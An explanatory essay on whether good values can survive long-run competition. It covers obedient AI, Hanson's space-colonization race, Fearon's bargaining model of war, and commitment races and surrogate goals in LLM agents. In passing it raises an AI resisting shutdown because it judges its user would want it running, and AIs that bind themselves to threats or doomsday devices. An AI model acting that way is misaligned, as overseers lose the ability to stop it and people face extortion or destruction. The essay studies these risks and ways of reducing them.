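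### Would an obedient AI respect a foolish wish?

Wei Dai thought that Christiano was too quick to dismiss people's preference for the present. If people would wish, after careful thought, that they had given far more weight to the long run, then even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value. An obedient AI would act on their mistaken preference, which a rival AI planning for its own distant goal would exploit.

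Christiano replied that he was picturing something like an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, rather than a narrow order such as "start a car company". The user doesn't have to know which resources will matter. If the user expects whatever rivals are gathering to be more useful, an AI that understands the user will gather the same things.

Wei Dai wasn't satisfied and gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman machine. The person may know that the machine is getting the better position and still have no idea what to do about it. They could let their own AI choose every move, playing only to win, but they would no longer control the game. On this view, people have to choose between an AI that leaves the planning to them and one that can keep up with competitors.

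Christiano's solution is for the AI to follow what its user would want after reflection, even where this goes beyond what the user now says or understands. This makes the AI more competitive, but it also makes it harder to be sure that the user is in charge. Wei Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being switched off if it believed that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people might want to insist on an off switch anyway, as a safeguard against error. They didn't settle how much less competitive this safeguard would make the AI. Christiano also worried that people might give their resources to some badly aimed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

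If every AI is obedient, the rivals' owners are short-sighted too, and their AIs have to respect their mistakes. Owners who insist on understanding and approving what their AI does are then at a disadvantage against owners who are willing to let their AI decide everything.

### When both sides can lose

Taylor's theorem requires a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Wei Dai objected that the real world isn't like that and built a small game to show what goes wrong. In this game, A wins, B wins, or both lose. A is less selfish than B and would be fairly content to see B win.

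| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 3 | 0 |
| **B wins** | 2 | 3 |
| **Both lose** | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can gamble, wait or surrender. If A gambles, it has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose. If A waits, B gets the same three options. If both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

On B's turn, gambling is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will gamble. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Gambling is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once and B wins without either agent taking a risk. A had the same moves as B and went first, but it loses because it cares more about avoiding disaster than about who wins.

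Christiano's essay had already given a reason to think the real contest is closer to the theorem than this. He argued that what is achievable in the very long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can change, so present decisions, unless they cause extinction, mainly affect how the parties divide it. He also expected groups with different aims to reach bargains that waste nothing. Wei Dai answered that this amounts to assuming coordination is easy. Christiano had conceded that bargaining might go badly wrong, and had no firm view on how likely that was.

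He was less worried about the advantage agents get from being willing to risk the world. He argued that extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident, so deliberate attackers are the greater danger even though there are fewer of them, but he acknowledged that technology could change this. Reckless agents can gain an advantage when others share the damage, but a gamble that ruins only the gambler leaves more for the cautious.

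Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote work on AGI and lock-in, noticed a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a precaution would save a tenth of everything. A group that owns 99 percent of the world gains 99 times as much from it as a group that owns 1 percent, so the large group has a strong reason to fund it and the small one has hardly any. If the large group funds it alone, the small one is just as safe and keeps a larger share of its resources to invest. The larger group is therefore at a disadvantage, regardless of its values.

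### Handicaps that fade and handicaps that last

A small handicap that lasts can matter more than a large one-time loss. If people with 99 percent of all wealth lost nine tenths of it at once, they would still own about 91 percent of what remained. But if their wealth instead grew one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, their share would fall to half in about 460 years, as the spenders' did.

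Several of the handicaps look temporary. Drift between generations could end once machines can store values exactly. People may become harder to kill or manipulate as medicine and trustworthy AI advisers improve, though only if they accept the precautions. Christiano hopes methods for aligning AI will also help people align institutions. Better ways to make binding promises would reduce the advantage of simple goals. Agents should lose less by checking their successors and stopping to think when there is little left to invent or decide.

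Scruples about means, concern for whether the world survives, and the wish to do something with resources besides gather more are part of what makes the values good, so no invention can remove them and leave those values intact. Good agents therefore can't rely on copying rivals who lack these limits. Christiano notes that they may not have to, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", though the good agents would have to act while they are still the majority.

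Even a temporary handicap can do permanent damage if the parties divide up the world while it lasts. Someone who is slow to act for a century may find that others already own everything worth having.

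## The race for unclaimed resources in space

Almost everything that a technologically mature civilization could use lies beyond Earth, and nobody owns it yet. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the sun's light. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) estimates that probes from Earth could ever reach around 10^22 stars. Most of them are very far away, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If matter is spread evenly, only an eighth of the reachable matter lies within half the maximum reachable distance.

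In the contest model, the prize includes only wealth that somebody could take. Much of the wealth on Earth has secure owners, but very little of the wealth in space does. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from appropriating outer space, though Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban covers private companies and materials they have already extracted.

The race would begin in the solar system. *How to make the future better* cites the chance to grab unowned resources there as one reason to care about rules for space. One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that whoever first began to surround the sun with solar collectors would have a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner might then have no rival left to race to the stars. The race to the stars matters if several independent parties reach that stage.

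### Hanson's colonization wave

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used economics to study why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. The same analysis applies to our own descendants. Colonists send out *seeds*, machines that can build a colony from raw materials. A seed lands at an *oasis*, such as a star, where the colony grows until it can launch its own seeds. Most seeds fail on the way. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce an earlier claim against ships flying at a large fraction of the speed of light.

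Suppose one group of colonists lets each colony grow for 80 years and then launches 1,000 seeds toward oases 10 light-years away. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, so the trip takes 20 years. One in 100 survives, so each colony founds ten others, and the group advances 10 light-years per century. A rival group's colonies launch after 60 years, when each can send only 100 seeds. On average one survives, which is barely enough to replace the parent colony, but this group advances 10 light-years every 80 years. After 10,000 years it is 250 light-years ahead.

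Hanson's condition for the strategy that prevails at the frontier is

maximize x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1,

where x is the distance between stops, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive on average. If N/A were above 1, some colonists could give up a few descendants to leave earlier or fly farther, and their line would pull ahead. The frontier therefore settles at N/A = 1, with enormous growth at each oasis and enormous losses between them.

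These losses make tougher seeds very valuable. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger per light-year raises that to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would yield as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones.

If colonies at the frontier act independently for enough generations, selection favors the ones that expand fastest, even if the colonists didn't start out wanting to expand quickly. Selection favored savers over spenders in the same way, but in space latecomers also find the best places taken.

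An oasis is useful to the colonists only while it lets them grow quickly, so they leave behind a good deal that would take too long to exploit. Hanson's model allows for a lone untouched system like ours in a large quiet region full of unused resources. Hanson did not estimate what fraction of resources the race would consume, though his paper's title suggests almost all of them.

### Those who stay behind

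Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes this life in more detail. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. Frontier colonists have few luxuries, though Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness. Those who fall slightly behind take wild risks to catch up, because a modest, reliable speed would leave them behind for good. If every colonist cared only about the race, the region far behind the frontier would look like a forest after a fast fire, with the kindling burned and the thick trunks still standing.

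That could change if a colony launched its seeds without quite exhausting its capital. The few colonists who remained could give up the race and develop what was left. Even if this happened at only a few oases, those colonists could later resettle the neighborhood. The race selects only weakly against leaving colonists behind, because doing so uses a tiny share of resources at places that no longer affect the frontier.

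This result gives some hope that values could survive competition, because competition strictly controls what frontier colonists do but has little control over what the settlers behind them value. Hanson calls the settlers' strategies "somewhat arbitrary", meaning that they depend on unpredictable details of the habits inherited from the colonists. Those habits could include a love of music as easily as a wish to pile up rocks. But the settlers must descend from someone who kept up at the frontier, so groups that refused to race would have few descendants among them.

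Hanson also assumes that settled oases take few resources to defend. An invader has to spend resources on an interstellar voyage, while the defender already has a star's resources at hand. The first settlers can then keep their oasis indefinitely, and their choices determine what the region is like long after the wave has passed.

### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman applied the argument from patience to Hanson's race. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start to expand at the same time into an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the other consists of power-maximizers he called Locusts. The first civilization can race as hard as the Locusts until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then spend resources on good lives.

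Its probes have to carry instructions to do so, which adds very little weight. Each probe already needs a capable AI, detailed maps of the sky and a vast technical library, and the extra instructions might enlarge this data by a billionth. The data are a small part of a probe that also carries engines, shielding and factories, so the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the power-maximizers had traveled 10 billion light-years, the others would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four days' travel near the speed of light. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the result far more.

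A speed advantage of one part in a trillion would be too small to matter, because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, so only those within some billions of light-years can be reached. In an endless race, the same advantage would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the faster civilization would be a trillion light-years ahead and would have surrounded the slower one.

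Shulman's figure includes the slowdown from carrying the instructions but not from any moral limits on how to race. A civilization that refused to dismantle an inhabited planet for fuel might lose much more than a trillionth of its speed.

Hanson largely conceded that a group that controls a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of whatever the race doesn't burn. But the group must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and leave its oases alone until they are too far behind the frontier to help in the race. He wrote that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that giving a probe self-control is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

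Another reader wondered whether the probes might suffer, with each failure like a death from starvation, and whether anyone would spend resources to create happiness in places they would never see. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel and machinery, with little room for minds. He also thought that launching the first seeds would take a huge collective effort, and that few people would support sending out machines whose only purpose was to spread. The reader became somewhat less pessimistic.

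Two civilizations could still be equally competitive and together burn most of the universe's resources. Shulman expected even the benevolent one to burn resources for speed at first, since reaching more galaxies would support more good lives in the end. But near the edge of the reachable universe there is nothing further to race for, so benevolent settlers would have no reason to burn the last resources there. They would stop well before that point, as the gain from extra speed shrank.

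### How much speed costs

Sandberg calculated what speed costs a civilization that can turn matter into energy with no losses. If it builds probes from a fraction f of its resources and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. The last column below gives the delay behind a beam of light over a million light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

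| Share used as launch energy | Resources per ton of probe | Speed | Delay behind light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 tons | 0.866c | 155,000 years |
| 90% | 10 tons | 0.995c | 5,000 years |
| 99% | 100 tons | 0.99995c | 50 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 0.9999995c | 6 months |

Each tenfold increase in the resources spent saves less time than the one before, but this alone doesn't stop a race. If the first to arrive takes the star, getting there six months or even an hour sooner can be worth the extra resources.

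Physical limits are a better reason to expect the race to stop. At such speeds, thin interstellar gas strikes a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg estimates that a one-meter cube would heat to the melting point of iron at a speed that takes about 12 tons of resources per ton of probe to reach. For a long, thin cylinder, the figure is about 96 tons. Dust grains could also damage the probe. Civilizations might find better materials or shields, but once all sides reach whatever limit remains, using more launch energy gives them no advantage.

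Even high-speed probes would use few resources compared with what they could gain. At 96 percent of the speed of light, the resources of one solar system could send at least 5,000 tons of probes toward every reachable star. In 10,000 years, a star like the sun emits a millionth of the light it will emit in its lifetime. A civilization that collected all of that light could launch about 1.5 million tons toward each of our galaxy's 100 billion or so stars at 99.5 percent of the speed of light. If the probes had to brake with perfect rockets, they could still deliver about 75,000 tons to each star.

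Long voyages that use few resources also weaken selection. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years at once, so his colonists pass through many generations. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in an earlier paper that a small part of a solar system could supply probes for every reachable galaxy, leaving later probes to settle the stars inside each one. Probes could still extend their range by stopping. At half the speed of light, the expansion of the universe limits a single launch to about 4 billion light-years in today's distances, while stopping to accelerate again every billion years raises that to about 7.5 billion. But so few stops give selection little time to favor the fastest colonists.

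Sandberg concludes that his calculations do not support the view that settling space wastes much of it. If two groups start together and know each other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster and win everywhere. This is much harsher for the poorer group than the basic contest, where a group that spends half as much as its rival still gets a third of the prize. A group might do better to delay its launch and improve its engines, since over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

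But even when rivals have reached the speed limit, each can still try to improve its odds by sending more probes. Sandberg acknowledges that this could consume any amount of resources.

### Two halves of a galaxy

In a 2026 online forum discussion, Wei Dai cited Hanson's race as a reason to doubt that competition for the long-run future is close to unit-sum, as the strategy-stealing argument requires. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a civilization could send a huge number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed using a very small fraction of its resources, though he was not confident and had not looked into it seriously. Wei Dai first replied that the energy needed grows without limit as a probe's speed approaches that of light. When another participant objected that getting still closer to the speed of light soon stops helping, Wei Dai agreed but argued that parties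 could instead compete by sending more colony ships and warships.

Wei Dai illustrated the idea with two parties that each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to burn, and their shares of the new galaxy equal their shares of the total burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

This is the basic contest with two parties and a prize of 1, the second galaxy. Each party burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it has, and finishes with 0.75. Each could have finished with 1 if they had divided the second galaxy peacefully, so the contest wastes a quarter of the two galaxies' total resources.

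The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the parties compete for 100 new galaxies, each would burn 25 under the contest formula, but each has only half a galaxy. Both therefore burn all they have, and each receives 50 galaxies. They lose 1 of the 101 galaxies, or about 1 percent.

| New galaxies | Each party burns | Share of everything lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | half of what it has | 25% |
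| 2 | everything | 33% |
| 10 | everything | 9% |
| 100 | everything | 1% |

The share of total resources lost to a race is greatest when the prize is twice what the parties already hold. As the prize grows beyond that, even the fiercest possible race wastes a shrinking share, because the parties can't use up resources they haven't reached. Most of the universe is far away, so there is strong reason to doubt that a race would consume nearly all of it.

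That 1 percent is still the whole settled galaxy, including whatever its inhabitants have built there. Suppose A's people love their home and will burn only a tenth of their half, while B burns all of its half. A keeps 0.45 of the old galaxy but wins only 9 of the 100 new ones, and B wins the other 91. So a race that wastes very little overall can still put heavy pressure on anyone who values what they already have.

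A participant who had spent time on the question over the previous year saw about a 30 percent chance, well below an earlier estimate, that Hanson was right and uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy. The participant noted that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, since settlers might use up only the starlight emitted during the race. Probes could also probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, though selection might matter more between galaxies. The participant considered extreme waste plausible and saw no strong argument either way.

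How much the race would waste depends largely on how quickly settlers can use up a star. If they can only use its light as it shines, the race will be over before they have used much of the star. Wei Dai suggested that they might instead use up the whole star at once by feeding its matter to small black holes, which turn mass directly into radiation. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also treats this uncertainty as decisive and calls the likely size of the waste "pretty unclear".

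### Repeated rounds, defense and war

A real expansion would have many rounds. If each prize is 100 times what the parties hold, they burn everything they hold in every round and still lose only about 1 percent overall, because the last prize is far larger than all the earlier ones combined. The loss is greater when prizes are smaller relative to what the parties hold. If each new prize only equals their current holdings, and they treat every round as if it were the last, they burn resources worth half of each prize. The total loss rises from 25 percent after one round to 46 percent after five, and eventually approaches half. Parties that looked further ahead might burn more or less, depending on how much a lead in one round helped them in the next.

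In these calculations, the contest for a resource ends when someone reaches it. Sandberg assumes that owners can keep what they claim, partly because they could destroy it rather than surrender it, leaving an invader with nothing. If attack is easier than Sandberg assumes, settled galaxies could be taken too. Owners would then have to devote resources to defense for as long as they had neighbors, and the race would continue after the reachable universe had been claimed.

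War could also destroy what the sides are fighting over, and Wei Dai thought that this possibility alone was enough to break the unit-sum assumption. Wei Dai also argued that some uses of matter work better on a large scale. The amount of waste entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so one large hole can absorb twice as much as two holes of half its mass combined. If that capacity determined how much a civilization could do, dividing the universe peacefully into two equal halves would lose half its value, and each side would gain by merging with the other or conquering it.

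Distance makes agreements hard to enforce once the ships have left. Forethought points out that civilizations in neighboring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, and each would prefer to leave the response to the others. Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy because strongly power-maximizing values seem unlikely to be common. If so, the best time to negotiate is before departure, while the parties can still watch one another.

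Insecure ownership might waste far more than the fuel used in the race. Computers need less energy per operation when their surroundings are colder, and the universe will cool for a very long time. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early can reduce what can be done with them by a factor of 10^30. An owner who feared losing a galaxy to a neighbor would have reason to use it up now, even if no attack ever came.

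## Threats, commitments and failed bargains

In Wei Dai's example, two parties race for a second galaxy and each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, when a peaceful division would have given each a whole one. Agents capable of travelling between galaxies should be able to see this and make a deal. Christiano expected such deals because any remaining waste would give every party a reason to change course, though he added that this wasn't obvious. Knowing that conflict is wasteful doesn't always prevent it, since governments fight wars they know are expensive.

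### Why a better deal than war usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrated the puzzle with two states that bargain over $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

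More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share of the prize lies between

p − a and p + b.

This *bargaining range* is as wide as the two sides' combined costs. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 percent, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B. A would demand more, but both sides would still prefer any split that gave A between $60 and $100 to war.

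The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy taking risks and that they consider all the losses a war would cause. Fearon thinks it matters a great deal in practice that some leaders let soldiers and citizens bear those losses, but he sets such cases aside. Intent alignment wouldn't help with them, since an obedient AI would ignore the same losses as its leader.

### Why states miss the deal

Optimism can eliminate the range of deals that both states prefer to war. If both are certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both at least that much. But Fearon argues that fully rational leaders would disagree about the odds only if one side knew something the other didn't, such as the condition of its weapons. That side could share what it knows, but states have a reason to exaggerate, so the other side may not believe it.

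Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong B would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and a weak B would have a 20 percent chance. A strong B will fight unless it gets at least $60, while a weak B will accept almost anything. If A offers $61, B accepts either way and A keeps $39. If A offers $1, a weak B accepts and leaves A with $99, but a strong B fights and leaves A with nothing on average. The low offer is worth an average of $49.50 to A, so A makes it and runs a 50 percent risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

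States can also fail to reach a deal when both know everything, because one of them couldn't be trusted to keep it. Suppose A and B share a resource that yields 100 units this year and 100 next year, and B will soon have much better AI. A would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 20 percent chance next year. Each side loses 10 units by fighting, and the winner takes all the remaining units from the resource.

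If they fight now, A can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units and B can expect 30. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes everything this year and 60 units next year, for totals of 160 and 40. But next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units from a war, so it wouldn't settle for 40. A can get at most 130 units in peace, 100 this year and 30 next year, so it attacks now. Fearon stresses that the shift in power leads to war only because B can't commit in advance to keeping the deal.

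Fearon finds prizes that seem impossible to share, such as a throne, a less convincing explanation for war, because states can compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid a war. The builders of a single dominant AI could give it a mixture of their goals, even though control of it might seem impossible to share. A lottery or a mixture works only if the losing side can't undo it later, which is again a commitment problem.

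### What AI might remove and what it might worsen

Inspection could prevent the war between A and a strong B. If A could verify B's strength, it would offer a strong B $61 and a weak B $1, and either would accept. Better analysis should also help when leaders disagree only because war is too complicated for them to predict. But some advantages disappear once a rival has seen them. If a state reveals how it would break into an enemy's computers, the enemy can repair the flaw. AI systems are also easy to copy and hide, so an inspector might never be sure of having found them all.

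Binding commitments could prevent the war over the shared resource. B could design the AI that will run its army next year to hand over the 60 units, and let A check the design. Until such methods exist, rapid progress in AI makes the problem worse, because it can change the balance of power within a year or two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

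*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes the same two difficulties, unequal information and problems of commitment and trust, among its seven risk factors. It treats conflict as one of three ways that groups of AI systems can fail, along with miscoordination and collusion. Solving the commitment problem has a drawback, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

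### Threats that nobody carries out

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that would cost her $500 and wipe out everything Bob has, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Paying costs Bob a tenth of what he could lose, so he is better off paying if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will press it if he refuses.

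If Bob refuses, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button, so he may not believe her threat. If she can program a machine to press it automatically when he refuses, he has good reason to pay. Alice then has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000, and nobody has destroyed anything. Someone who looked only for wars and ruined property would conclude that bargaining had worked.

Christiano raised a much larger version of this problem. Suppose one group holds 99 percent of the world's resources and another holds 1 percent, and the smaller group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. The larger group keeps 50 percent if it gives in, and either keeps 99 percent or loses everything if it refuses. It should therefore give in if it thinks there is more than about a 49 percent chance that the threat is real.

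The minority risks 1 percent to gain 49. Even if it always carries out its threat after a refusal, the threat is worth making as long as the majority gives in more than 2 percent of the time. The majority would be risking 99 percent to gain the last 1 percent, so the same strategy is worthwhile for it only if the minority gives in more than 99 percent of the time.

The example assumes that the minority can destroy the world, that the majority failed to stop it from acquiring the means, and that the minority doesn't mind the risk to itself. If those conditions hold, values that tolerate destruction gain influence at the expense of values that don't, as in Wei Dai's game, where the more cautious agent surrendered at once.

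### Commitment races

Bob's best defense is to act before Alice. If he has already programmed his bank never to pay, and she knows it, she has nothing to gain from her threat and could lose $500. If she programs her machine first, his refusal comes too late. Both therefore have a reason to hurry.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered powerful agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

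Kokotajlo points out that an agent can resist a rival's commitment only if it binds itself before it learns of that commitment, regardless of which commitment was made first. This rewards agents for committing while they still know little about each other, and they may make bad commitments as a result. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They meet years later, discover that they define fairness differently, and go to war.

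Two well-known definitions of a fair split show how this could happen. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A can use all of them, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each side 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so A gets about 67 units and B gets about 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117, and each thinks the other is trying to force an unfair deal.

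One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would face pressure to commit before they had time to become wise. Another is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people can't rewrite their own minds to make a threat credible, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. AIs may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. He wasn't certain that the problem was big. Agents have less reason to rush into commitments if many others refuse on principle to reward bullies, because a reckless commitment then mostly leads to fights.

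The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, gives a similar example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But a rival who knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer to leave its commitment unconditional.

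A party can reduce the damage by sometimes accepting an unfair offer. If A insists on 67 units, B can accept slightly less than 75 percent of the time. A then gets just under 50 units on average, so it gains nothing by insisting, and the two fight about a quarter of the time instead of always. This works well when the parties' ideas of fairness differ only a little. The majority would have to refuse more than 98 percent of the time to make the doomsday threat unprofitable in the same way, and it would lose everything if the minority had already bound itself to carry out the threat.

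### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a person gives an AI so that other agents will threaten that goal instead of something the person cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against him unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, and Bob is unharmed if she carries out the threat.

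In the button example, suppose Bob's AI pays the $1,000 nine times in ten, and Alice presses the button after every refusal. Bob loses 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = $1,900 on average. If Alice threatens to burn $500 of her own money instead, his average loss falls to $900. She gains $850 on average in both cases, so she has no reason to object. But she will switch only if she believes Bob's AI will pay just as often to stop her burning her own money.

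Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared the models' responses. Training a model on examples worked much better than explaining the idea to it. So did having a model detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and pass it to a fresh copy that knew nothing about surrogate goals. These two methods matched the responses about equally well, but rewriting had fewer side effects. An AI with a badly installed surrogate goal might, for example, try to stop people from burning money when nobody was threatening anyone. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the comparison doesn't show whether a real threatener would trust the AI.

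Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what would have happened without it. Such agreement can be hard to reach. In the version of Chicken below, two players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 3 points on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 points and refuses the coin toss.

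Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suggest a way around this. Each player writes down a move, and a binding contract specifies, for each pair of written moves, what the players actually do and what payments they make.

| Moves | Points in the original game | Points under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
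| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra points come from the second player's third option, which is to concede, giving the first player 8 points and keeping none. The second player would never do this without compensation, but the contract requires the first player to compensate them. Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should make the same moves. Neither player ever does worse than before, and the worst result is much less bad.

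Even with the contract, if both players write "dare", they must crash with a probability of 5 in 12, because a milder penalty would tempt them to dare more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that randomly generated games allow such improvements much more often when contracts can include payments. If the players can also make bets with an outsider, improvements exist in almost every game where the total to be divided isn't fixed.

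Agents can also agree to bargain as before but, if bargaining fails, to replace a ruinous fight with a less harmful one. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without the device. They might even simulate a war and honor the result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this approach *renegotiation*. They show that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent will want to take part and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely.

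Those assumptions may not hold. Making conflict less harmful can encourage larger demands, just as insurance can encourage carelessness, so each side needs assurance that the other won't ask for more. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original dispute. An AI that has already made a crude, irreversible threat may be unable to join. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, though it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

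Even when the methods work, they don't change either side's bargaining power. Alice still collects her $1,000 nine times in ten, and the doomsday minority could still get its half. Safe Pareto improvements can prevent the ruin that follows a failed bargain, but they don't protect scrupulous agents from losing resources to those who make threats.

### Trades between moral views

Value can also be lost without a fight or a threat, when groups fail to make a trade that would have benefited them all. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such trades in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). In their example, one group wants a future that most people today would recognize as wonderful, and a single galaxy gives it nearly everything it wants. The other group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and so value every galaxy. The first group could take the Milky Way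 and leave the rest to the second.

Suppose two groups each own half of every one of 1,000 galaxies. The first cares 99 percent about the Milky Way and 1 percent about everything else, and the second cares about all the galaxies equally. If they don't trade, each gets 50 percent of what it wants. If the first group trades its share of the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it gets 99 percent and the second gets 99.9 percent. Without the trade, each group would miss out on about half of its ideal future, even though nobody would have destroyed anything.

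Groups can sometimes also share the same resources. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. A minority that cares about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, if good treatment is cheap. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make such trades easier to find and to make unbreakable contracts possible.

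Trade helps much less when both groups want as many resources as possible and have different, very specific uses for them. Groups whose values seem similar can also have little to offer each other. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, may gain less from trading with each other than from trading with an environmentalist. A majority might also ban something it dislikes but a minority values highly, and a few powerful people might exclude other moral views from the bargain.

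Bargains may also be easier to reach before people become rich. Someone who wants a comfortable life first and more galaxies second will, while still poor, give up a claim to distant galaxies for little in return. Once rich, the same person may want every additional galaxy as much as the last and be much harder to satisfy.

Threats could undo these gains, because people who care about very different things can extort each other as well as trade. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, he could pay her to treat them well, but she could also threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he may think the world is worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody carried out a threat.

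Threats that people do carry out could be worse still. If 1 percent of all resources went to deliberate harm, and each unit of harm outweighed 100 units of good, the harm would cancel all the good done with the other 99 percent. How heavily harm counts depends on one's moral view, and Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't studied threats in depth. Little public research on them exists, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely. A legal system might reliably prevent them, but it isn't obvious that every group would accept such a system or that it would last.

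## Institutions that no longer depend on people

A legal system protects people from threats only while those who run it have reasons to protect them. Some of those reasons are practical. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and writers and preachers need an audience. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions have served people fairly well partly because of these needs, and that AI could remove them without rebelling.

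People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because an economy or army that lets its people starve soon stops working. The second kind is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen an advanced society without it. Once AI can do the work, a company or state can spend less on people with little harm to itself, and use the savings to compete. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people may have less influence to lose than this argument assumes, if institutions already serve them badly.

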